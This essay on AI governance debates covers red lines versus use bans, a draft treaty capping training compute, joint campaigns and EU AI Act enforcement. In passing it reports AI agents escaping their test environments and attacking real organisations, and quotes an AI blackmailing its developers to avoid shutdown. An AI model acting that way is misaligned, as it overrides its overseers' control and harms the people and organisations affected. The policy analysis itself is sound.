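Another objection is that warnings of catastrophe make AI products seem more capable than they are. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. Jecker and colleagues argue more cautiously that companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they guide the public on its ethics. Such a conflict can bias people's judgement without their noticing, so this argument does not assume that anyone is lying.

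Big Technology replies that the warnings are terrible marketing. Politicians have responded with calls for hearings and pauses, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. Richards and colleagues, though critics themselves, also think most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere.

Even if the charge were true, it would show little about the size of the risk, because a company can profit from exaggerating a real danger. The conflict of interest would matter more if catastrophe were likely, because the people deciding when to stop would have the most to gain from continuing. Häggström concedes something close to this when he writes that the heads of the three leading labs give "at least lip service" to safety and race ahead anyway.

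### Rules that suit the largest companies

Gebru calls what is happening "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. She said in an interview that AI companies are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House two days before that interview.

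Richards and colleagues give a more specific example. A government worried about an autonomous AI beyond human control has reason to restrict open-source release, the free publication of models or their training data. Such a rule may also make AI less transparent and hinder efforts to prevent monopolies. Their co-author Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which might itself benefit from a monopoly.

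The White House agreement is poor evidence against campaigners for catastrophic-risk red lines, because it set voluntary standards, which they are not asking for. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have held back OpenAI, the leader, and let its rivals catch up with GPT-4. Legislators can also exempt small developers with a computing threshold like California's. Limits on open release are harder to defend against this objection, because universities, small firms and independent auditors depend on open models. If catastrophe were likely, the limits might be justified, though they would still harm these groups. The objection therefore holds at any level of risk, but it applies only to particular remedies and is no reason to rank catastrophic risk lower.

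### Who gets a seat

The DAIR statement agrees with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions. It also opposes leaving them to academics because, it says, most of those enjoying the AI boom are financially beholden to Silicon Valley. It calls for a say for the people AI already affects, such as immigrants facing "digital border walls", women whom the authorities force to wear specific clothing, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models.

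Jecker and colleagues support the complaint with a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which African and South American countries were not represented. They consider this a problem of knowledge as well as fairness, because AI's effects depend on local conditions that distant developers may not understand.

Häggström observes that extinction would strike everyone equally, which gives excluded people a stake in preventing it. They still have no say in how to prevent it or who bears the burden. If catastrophe is likely, their claim to take part in these decisions is stronger. Negotiating red lines at the United Nations would partly address this, since every member state would have a voice there. But a government that uses cameras to police women's clothing would not represent those women's interests.

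### Who has moved since 2023

In October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Gebru still called claims of existential risk overblown. In November, Duran (2026) interviewed her in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* about whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she told CNN that hypothetical autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draw attention away from discrimination and opaque decision-making.

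One of her complaints, reported in MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina*, is that the time between a company's technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking. She thinks politicians write bad laws because they rely on press releases instead of consulting expert mathematicians. This worry differs from displacement because here the alarm does produce legislation.

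Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, dismissed existential risk in 2023 as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted in Häggström). She has since signed one of the joint campaigns. She may now take the risk more seriously, or she may only support the campaign's other demands.

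## Why some catastrophic-risk advocates object to putting use bans first

Some catastrophic-risk advocates also want to keep the two agendas apart, though they accept that surveillance and manipulation are harmful. They worry that a movement that starts with use bans will spend the years that matter most on rules that cannot stop a superintelligent AI.

ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, calls on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, for a worldwide prohibition on developing AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, set out a similar demand as a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Neither ControlAI's demand nor the draft treaty includes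 a ban on surveillance, social scoring or manipulation.

### Loss of control may involve no forbidden use

Loss of control can begin while a developer is still training or testing a model, before anyone has put it to a forbidden use. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during a test. Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not cover such a case, because it bans particular uses, such as social scoring and some facial recognition.

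Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, along with cyberattacks and new biological weapons, among the dangers of AI as a tool. They think it could produce extreme concentrations of power, but write that "humanity can probably survive" such dangers. They are more afraid of AI systems that stop being tools and permanently disempower people.

Scher and colleagues come closest to arguing directly against use bans when they discuss the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits armies from using lasers designed to blind people and states from transferring them. They cite it as a precedent for banning a technology in advance, but point out that its wording would not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. They think one accident with superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so their prohibition also covers the steps that lead to superintelligence.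 Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control every computer that might run it, which is more invasive than controlling the few sites that can train one.

This argument is persuasive about loss of control, but it shows only that use bans cannot replace a red line, not that they should come later. It applies less well to AI that helps someone make biological weapons. In that case a person does have a forbidden purpose, and a use ban falls short because punishing the culprit does not undo an epidemic.

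### What the draft treaty prohibits

Article I of the draft commits each state not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They therefore limit the computing used in training, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

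Article IV sets the limits:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The state reports the code and data in advance, US and Chinese inspectors on site approve the run in writing, and developers use only pre-approved techniques |
| Over 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Over 10<sup>23</sup>, as further training of a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

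The upper limit is one-hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 treats a model as frontier AI. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the permitted computation. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

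Article V requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and a cheat with one small hidden cluster would make slow progress. Article VIII restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because models could otherwise keep improving without exceeding the limit.

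These prohibitions apply regardless of what anyone does with a finished model. A laboratory that trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, hoping to use it for cancer research, breaks the rules even if it then locks the model away unused, unless it has an exemption. An interior ministry that runs an older model on declared chips to read its citizens' messages does not break them, and the inspectors would be looking for prohibited training and research instead.

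Purpose does matter for exemptions. The treaty's technical body may allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and research on specific applications stays legal. But an oppressive purpose does not make a small training run unlawful under the treaty.

### Time is short

ControlAI says that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. They think AI systems might then improve their successors within months or a few years.

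On that schedule, a movement would not have time to win use bans before starting on red lines. The EU's use bans took more than five years to go from the first joint demand for red lines to enforcement. A second campaign that began now and took as long would finish in 2032.

The short deadline is also a problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that the START agreement on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If superintelligence does arrive before 2030, a treaty negotiated at that speed would come too late even without any campaign against facial recognition. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will, and they propose starting with easier steps such as transparency measures. Even with a short deadline, different people can work on both agendas at once.

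### One demand or a long list

García Martínez of ControlAI held over 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she compares a policy proposal to a building. She says campaigners should protect the parts that hold it up rather than "lose the permit because you insisted on a particular windowsill".

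Her example is carbon pricing. A campaigner who can accept either a tax or tradable permits keeps allies whom a campaigner insisting on one would lose, and each further choice creates another disagreement. She is discussing the details of a single policy, but the same reasoning applies to adding whole policies, such as a ban on police cameras, which could lose the support of lawmakers who like the cameras.

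ControlAI's campaign is some evidence for this approach. Staffers and MPs warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and over 125 UK lawmakers now support the campaign. Finding the first ten was slow, but after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party made less difference to a meeting than factors such as a background in computing.

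The signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, though. The statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, but it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is much milder than a prohibition. Nobody tested whether fewer people would sign a broader statement. Sponsoring legislation is a stronger commitment than signing. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment that would create binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. The House had not yet considered it.

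Soares (2025) makes a related complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* about people who believe AI may kill everyone but talk to politicians about lesser concerns. He calls this "useless at best" because it draws attention away from the real problem, and "harmful at worst" because listeners sense that something is off.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz talked about losing a race with China and J.D. Vance about protecting incumbent companies,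 as if AI were an ordinary industry. He thought people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He admits that the episode is consistent with both conclusions.

He has since found some support for his own view in the advance praise for his book. Of seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials he contacted declined to comment, and endorsing a book is much easier than voting for a ban. His friend still isn't sure the bill should have been bolder.

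Soares's standard would exclude more than use bans. He objects, for example, to people whose real worry is superintelligence saying that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. By that test, someone who leads with a red line on weapons help may also be avoiding the subject, so catastrophic-risk advocates disagree among themselves about narrow and broad demands too. Soares does accept working together "in areas where our interests overlap", which would allow a joint campaign with rights advocates, as long as people say plainly what they think the main problem is.

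### Who would oppose each demand

Police forces, interior ministries and companies that sell cameras all have reasons to resist a ban on facial recognition. A campaign that asks only for a halt to superintelligence does not have to fight them. The draft treaty's governing council would also start with only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so both would have to agree to a clause on domestic surveillance.

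But a narrow demand also has powerful opponents. García Martínez reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections to unseat politicians they considered insufficiently supportive of AI development. She also quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon, though these companies lobby on much besides AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the US lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A cap on training threatens a frontier developer's whole business, unlike a ban on police cameras, which would cost it very little.

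### Existing law and present harms

Another argument for concentrating on catastrophe is that the law already covers many present harms. An employer who uses software to reject applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law, and EU data protection law restricted the processing of biometric data before the AI Act existed. By contrast, even SB 53 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

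Existing law has gaps, however, such as the one the EU closed with its ban on AI-generated intimate images. García Martínez says the spread of such images led some British parliamentarians to ask whether current law was adequate. Existing law also applies to some failures of control, and US authorities are already investigating the Hugging Face attack without any red line. The law lacks a way to act before an irreversible disaster. That is a reason to add red lines, but it doesn't justify leaving gaps in protection against present harms.

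### How rights advocates can reply

Rights advocates can answer that the narrow demand lacks mass support. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, which is roughly one British adult in a thousand. They have sent over 10,000 emails, around fifteen for each MP. The campaign is respectable but small compared with the number of people who deal with automated decisions at work or in the welfare system. García Martínez herself credits deepfakes with drawing political attention to the harms of AI, so concern about a present harm has helped a campaign about extinction.

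Another reply is that a state which accepts no limits on surveillance of its own people seems unlikely to let foreigners inspect its laboratories. Articles IX and X of the draft treaty provide for interviews with AI researchers, monitoring of their employment and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Governments would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, offer asylum to whistleblowers from other countries and refrain from punishing their own.

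The historical record only partly supports this reply. The Soviet Union closely watched its own citizens, yet in 1987 it agreed to thirteen years of inspections at designated missile facilities. But the permanent monitors at former missile factories had to stay outside, where they could weigh and scan departing vehicles, and letting foreigners interview scientists is a much larger concession. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or an intrusion on their sovereignty. Whether they would accept them for AI may therefore depend more on how frightened they are than on how they treat their citizens. The draft's two leading members, the United States and China, could also each block a surprise inspection on their own territory, because it would need the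 governing council's unanimous approval.

The inspections raise a rights problem too. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers for "authoritarian abuse". They consider the present course worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. A use ban that forbade turning the monitoring system on the general public would be another safeguard.

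Finally, people whom AI is already harming have no reason to wait, which was also Mitchell's complaint about the pause letter. ControlAI does not ask anyone to drop another cause, and Scher and colleagues expect that people who care more about unemployment or misuse might support a halt for their own reasons. But Finke points out that signatories to such an agreement must eventually decide when to relax its limits, which requires agreeing on why they signed. A government that wanted protection from job losses might keep the limits long after one that feared only loss of control was ready to relax them.

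### If superintelligence were decades away

Several of these arguments don't depend on when dangerous AI arrives. A model that escaped its developer's control in 2060 might never have been put to a forbidden use, so use bans would be no better at preventing the escape than they would be today. Soares's case for saying what one believes would be just as strong, and police forces would still resist surveillance bans.

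The case for putting red lines first would be much weaker if campaigners could try again in the next parliament. They could win use bans, see how enforcement worked and then return for the rest. Losing a vote because the list of demands was too long would also matter less.

One part of the argument from time would hold even if superintelligence were fifty years away, because it concerns how long governments will be able to check compliance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the treaty's upper limit would, after a little over four years, match one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. To hold abilities steady, governments would have to cut both the limit and the minimum size of the clusters they monitor by two-thirds every year. Eventually inspectors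 would have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they want to restrict research as well as computing. Governments would therefore have a reason to start tracking AI chips now, while few companies make them, though chip tracking and a ban on police cameras could begin in the same year.

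## Joint campaigns and what each one asked for

ControlAI advises campaigners to keep their demands few, but it has also endorsed a declaration of 33 principles on subjects from superintelligence to children's chatbots. Two large campaigns have each combined the concerns of both camps in one text. Neither has yet produced a law or treaty, but they give some evidence of what a broad coalition gains, and their records show who will sign a combined demand and which parts of it last.

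### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025, when Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist, presented it at the UN General Assembly. According to Fast Company (2025), the organisers were the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the AI governance organisation The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign therefore started out closer to the catastrophic-risk agenda.

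Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported over 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reported that about 70 organisations also signed, many of them dedicated to AI safety. By July 2026 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* listed over 300 people and more than 90 organisations.

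The signatories come from both camps. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the protest group PauseAI signed. So did Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Thibaut Bruttin of Reporters Without Borders, and Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy has long campaigned for bans on social scoring. Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, two members of the European Parliament who negotiated the AI Act, also signed.

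The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but the text they signed does not propose any particular red line. The dangers it mentions include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and "systematic human rights violations". Surveillance and social scoring appear only in the campaign's answers to common questions, as examples of possible red lines. The organisers add that they do not endorse any specific example and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

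A person could therefore sign while opposing a ban on police cameras or doubting that AI will ever replicate itself. This makes it easier to collect signatures, but signatories have put off the argument over what to prohibit, which is close to the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about.

Some supporters understood the campaign to cover surveillance. In *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview by the global civil-society alliance CIVICUS, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO said the campaign's proposed safeguards covered social scoring and mass surveillance. He said a future treaty should prohibit both uses and behaviours of AI.

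### Surveillance drops off the list

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in six months with diplomats, company researchers and civil-society groups. They report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
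- children's safety

The campaign originally gave four examples of forbidden AI behaviour and six of forbidden uses. The four behaviours were uncontrolled cyberattack agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down, and all of them fit easily into the six areas. Among the uses, autonomous weapons, children's safety and mass persuasion also fit clearly. Impersonating humans might count as manipulation, and letting AI launch nuclear weapons might go with autonomous weapons. Mass surveillance and social scoring, which the campaign had grouped as one example, do not fit any of the six areas.

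Rights advocates got part of what they wanted. The list covers manipulation and the exploitation of children, both subjects of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as well as extinction risks. But its six areas omit the demand that European digital-rights groups put first when they began asking for red lines in 2021.

"Independently" is too strong a word, because the campaign convened all the workshops and had already published its examples. One of the six workshops, the Athens Roundtable, brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London.

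The campaign has not explained the omission, and at least three explanations are plausible:

- **Governments resisted it.** The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and surveillance is something that states themselves do. They list participants from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, so the pressure need not have come from China.
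- **People thought it was settled.** All 193 members of UNESCO had already adopted its non-binding Recommendation, which covers mass surveillance and social scoring.
- **The wrong people were in the room.** Experts on frontier models may simply have talked about what frontier models can do.

The case for a coalition depends partly on which explanation is right. If diplomats objected to including surveillance, a treaty covering both agendas would meet the same resistance, but if too few surveillance specialists attended, the organisers could fix that by inviting more. Either way, the alliance did not protect one of the rights camp's main demands. The number of signatories kept growing in the same months, so there is no sign that the omission drove many people away, though some may not have noticed it.

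### What became of the deadline

The organisers had proposed steps towards an agreement by the end of 2026. Governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states, would publish a fuller list in Geneva in July. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing governments would issue a joint statement opening talks on a treaty.

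The campaign held a workshop during the Indian summit, but its account of the year includes no government endorsement there. The Dialogue did meet in Geneva. It will next meet in New York in May 2027 (UN India, *From AI to 'killer robots'*), after the campaign's deadline. On 7 September 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that four months remained and no agreement existed.

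UN Secretary-General António Guterres then set a later date. Speaking in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted international oversight to ensure that humanity keeps control of the technology. As of December 2026, the campaign is about to miss its deadline, and the UN's timetable runs to late 2027. Guterres's request was also looser than the campaign's, because a framework for managing risk need not prohibit anything.

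The campaign has some results beyond signatures. Its organisers have talked to diplomats from over twenty countries, and a UNESCO network of academics and civil-society groups now has a subgroup on red lines. These results are modest, but they matter because somebody has to draft the definitions before governments can adopt them. The organisers' claims about political support need more caution. They count Pope Francis among the leaders who have backed binding guardrails since the launch, although he died five months before it.

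### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, sought a coalition mainly of American unions, churches, parents' groups and political commentators, rather than scientists and former presidents. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) bears the dates of a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January, and the institute published it on 4 March. The published text has 33 principles, although Dawn reported 34.

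*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories from both the left and the right, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed, as did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who had ridiculed existential risk in 2023.

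The declaration is stricter than the Global Call on catastrophic risk. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. It would also require AI systems to have an off-switch and bar developers from designing them to replicate themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Another principle opposes lock-in.

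The principles on manipulation also hold that AI should not cause addiction through manipulation, flattery or emotional attachment, and that companies must not use emotional leverage on children. One privacy principle would give people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, including what AI systems infer about them. Another would stop AI from exploiting data about users' mental or emotional states.

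The declaration does not use the word "surveillance". A lawyer could argue that mass surveillance violates its general principle that AI must not curtail individual liberty, free speech, religious practice or association. The specific privacy protections fit surveillance poorly, though. A man whose face a police camera scans in a shopping centre is not a "user", so the rule on emotional data would not protect him. The right to delete data would help only after the police had collected it, and only if he knew. The declaration would therefore do more to restrain companies that sell chatbots than to restrain governments.

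Bannon and Whittaker could agree on this text partly because signatories commit only to the "spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology-policy organisation, signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition need more work. Its reservation did not concern superintelligence or privacy, which suggests that a coalition like this may split over how to regulate business before it splits between its ethics and safety camps.

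Even advocates of a narrow demand signed the declaration. ControlAI signed as an organisation, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed as an individual. Signing did not require them to change their own campaigns, which still concentrate on superintelligence. Their signatures are good evidence that the two camps can share a statement of values, but weak evidence that either would lobby for the other's clauses.

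Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, and 9 percent disagreed. Seventy-seven percent supported protecting children from emotional manipulation by AI.

This is a campaign's own poll, published to support its own text, and the wording favored the campaign's position. In the main question, one option combined human control, privacy rights, child protection and accountable companies, while the other described fast progress with few heavy rules. Eighty percent chose the first, but the result does not show which part of it they supported. The published summary gives no separate figure for privacy. The poll also did not ask whether people would still support a superintelligence ban in a bill that restricted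 the police, which is the question that matters for a coalition. The difference between the two figures gives some support to the idea that child protection can bring people to a campaign about superintelligence, but respondents judged each principle separately.

The results beyond signatures have mostly been about children and families. Hardin reports an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Five days after the launch, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. An organisation founded to prevent extreme risks thus got a state government's cooperation on a present harm. The announcement included nothing on superintelligence, so this cooperation has not yet visibly helped that half of the agenda.

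### Texts that asked for one thing

The Future of Life Institute also has a narrower Statement on Superintelligence, which calls only for a prohibition on developing it. Its initial signatories included Hinton, Steve Wozniak and Mary Robinson.

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a milder text, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the UAE, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability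 thresholds.

| Text | Signatories | On catastrophic risk | On surveillance and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | Agree on red lines by the end of 2026; content left open | Both among the examples, neither endorsed |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Unions, churches, conservatives, progressives and AI safety groups | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Manipulation covered, surveillance not named |
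| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists, celebrities and former officials | Prohibit superintelligence | Neither |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | 22 political leaders | Testing, incident reports and perhaps a new UN institution | Neither among the reported demands |

Only the last text won over a group of serving leaders. Its timing and mild wording seem to explain this better than its narrowness, because the Statement on Superintelligence is just as narrow and its best-known supporters are much like those of the broad campaigns. The last text asks for no prohibition, and two heads of government or state launched it after AI agents had broken out of their tests and attacked real organisations. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes those incidents as part of the background.

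Adding present harms to a text also does not seem to have driven away people who worry about superintelligence. Bannon, Rice, Bengio, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the businessman Richard Branson and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed both of the institute's texts. Six public figures are a small and unrepresentative sample, and signing requires little of them, but their support for both texts goes against the prediction that each extra demand loses supporters. Legislative votes on a narrow bill and a broad one would be a better test.

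### A human rights official asks for red lines

Volker Türk is the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and his office routinely deals with surveillance issues. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He said an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". In the speech, transcribed in *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), he asked the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, backed by independent verification.

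This is the strongest example of someone from the rights side taking up the other camp's demand. Türk treated it as consistent with his job, and a week later he made the connection explicit in a written statement, which The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* summarises. He wrote that AI harms "are not hypothetical" and cited discrimination and increasingly powerful surveillance tools. He also warned that failures of AI agents could halt essential services and put all human rights at risk, including the rights to life and food.

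His speech also shows how the two subjects can stay apart even when one person cares about both. Much later in it, in a passage on protest and free expression, Türk described digital surveillance as a growing tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, but he did not propose a red line against it. He was willing to ask for bans on particular uses of AI, since he had earlier supported an urgent prohibition on weapons that kill without human involvement. The speech also covered wars, poverty and prisons, so he may have had no time to say more. Still, someone who heard only his call for red lines would have taken the phrase to be about AI escaping human control.

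Türk promised to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce risks. His call came two weeks before the leaders' statement, but there is no evidence that it influenced them. His call probably helps catastrophic-risk advocates by making it harder to dismiss their concern as a distraction from human rights.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Mary Robinson, treated the two subjects more evenly. In a declaration on AI, they named both mass surveillance and catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks as urgent problems. They called for a more inclusive global dialogue on governing AI, a much weaker request than Türk's.

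### Who stayed away

The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the countries whose leaders endorsed the September call. Reports of the launch do not give their reasons. The US and China, where the leading AI companies are based, were already discussing AI safety with each other, and senior officials from both had met the day before. France had named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency, so indifference probably does not explain its absence. None of the four can have been reacting to surveillance bans, because the call did not include any. The Global Call, which did give surveillance as an example, has no serving head of government among its best-known signatories, but the campaign invited individuals and organisations to sign, not governments.

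OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the Global Call, but some of their staff did, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's Ian Goodfellow and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Among companies that build leading models, the Chinese developer Z.ai did sign as an organisation. eWeek attributes the industry's absence to reluctance about binding rules, which would apply to either kind of prohibition. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million US military contract. The Global Call's organisers report that over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their own employers to keep the same limits.

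Dawn reports that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House had already accused the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Pro-Human Declaration, of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. They were criticising the institute's work in general. Dawn's article appeared the day after the launch, too early to show whether the declaration's clauses on children and privacy would win over any of these critics.

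The rights groups EDRi and AlgorithmWatch are not among the Global Call's signatory organisations. They may have declined or never received an invitation. AlgorithmWatch has published criticism of longtermism, which would be reason enough to decline, though signing the Call does not require accepting longtermism.

Some rights groups now take catastrophic risk seriously without joining either of the big campaigns. Fight for the Future, a US group known for campaigning against AI surveillance and warfare, responded in September 2026 when AI executives called for a slowdown. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, says people should believe the industry about the danger but not trust it to regulate itself. She wants strict rules that deal with the harm AI companies have already done and prevent future harm. Her position combines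 the accountability argument of the 2023 critics with the alarm they rejected.

Other groups have gone further. In late September more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reports that they included members of IFEX, an international network that defends free expression. Media Rights Agenda is a Nigerian press-freedom organisation, whereas AI safety institutes started the Global Call. Its support for a moratorium shows that a group can move from defending present rights to opposing the development of frontier AI without going through a joint campaign.

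## Whether use bans set a precedent for capability bans

Supporters of the precedent argument think that existing bans on surveillance and social scoring can help persuade legislatures to ban certain capabilities in frontier models. They expect that after a legislature enacts a use ban, authorities will enforce it, or the people it binds will at least accept it. Lawmakers will then conclude that AI bans work and extend the same form of prohibition to capabilities. The EU has already enacted its use bans, so the argument now depends on whether the later steps follow.

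### Enforcement of Article 5

The EU began enforcing its use bans on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after they took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces the bans for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover everything else, including police cameras and most workplace software.

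Many member states were late in designating those national authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states, as Marcelin (2026) reported in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note.

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it acted within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Some asked about model safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The "first enforcement test" in Euronews' October article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*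 (2026), involved AI laboratories, not police cameras or social scoring.

No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 5. If lawmakers learn from enforcement, their first lessons will therefore come from the rules for models, whereas the precedent argument requires them to come from the use bans.

Complaints could change this. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), anyone can now report a suspected violation to the AI Office if they give their name and the Office supervises the system. Someone who suspects the local police of using live facial recognition would normally have to complain to the national authority instead, though the Office may forward a complaint. People with inside knowledge of a model provider can report anonymously.

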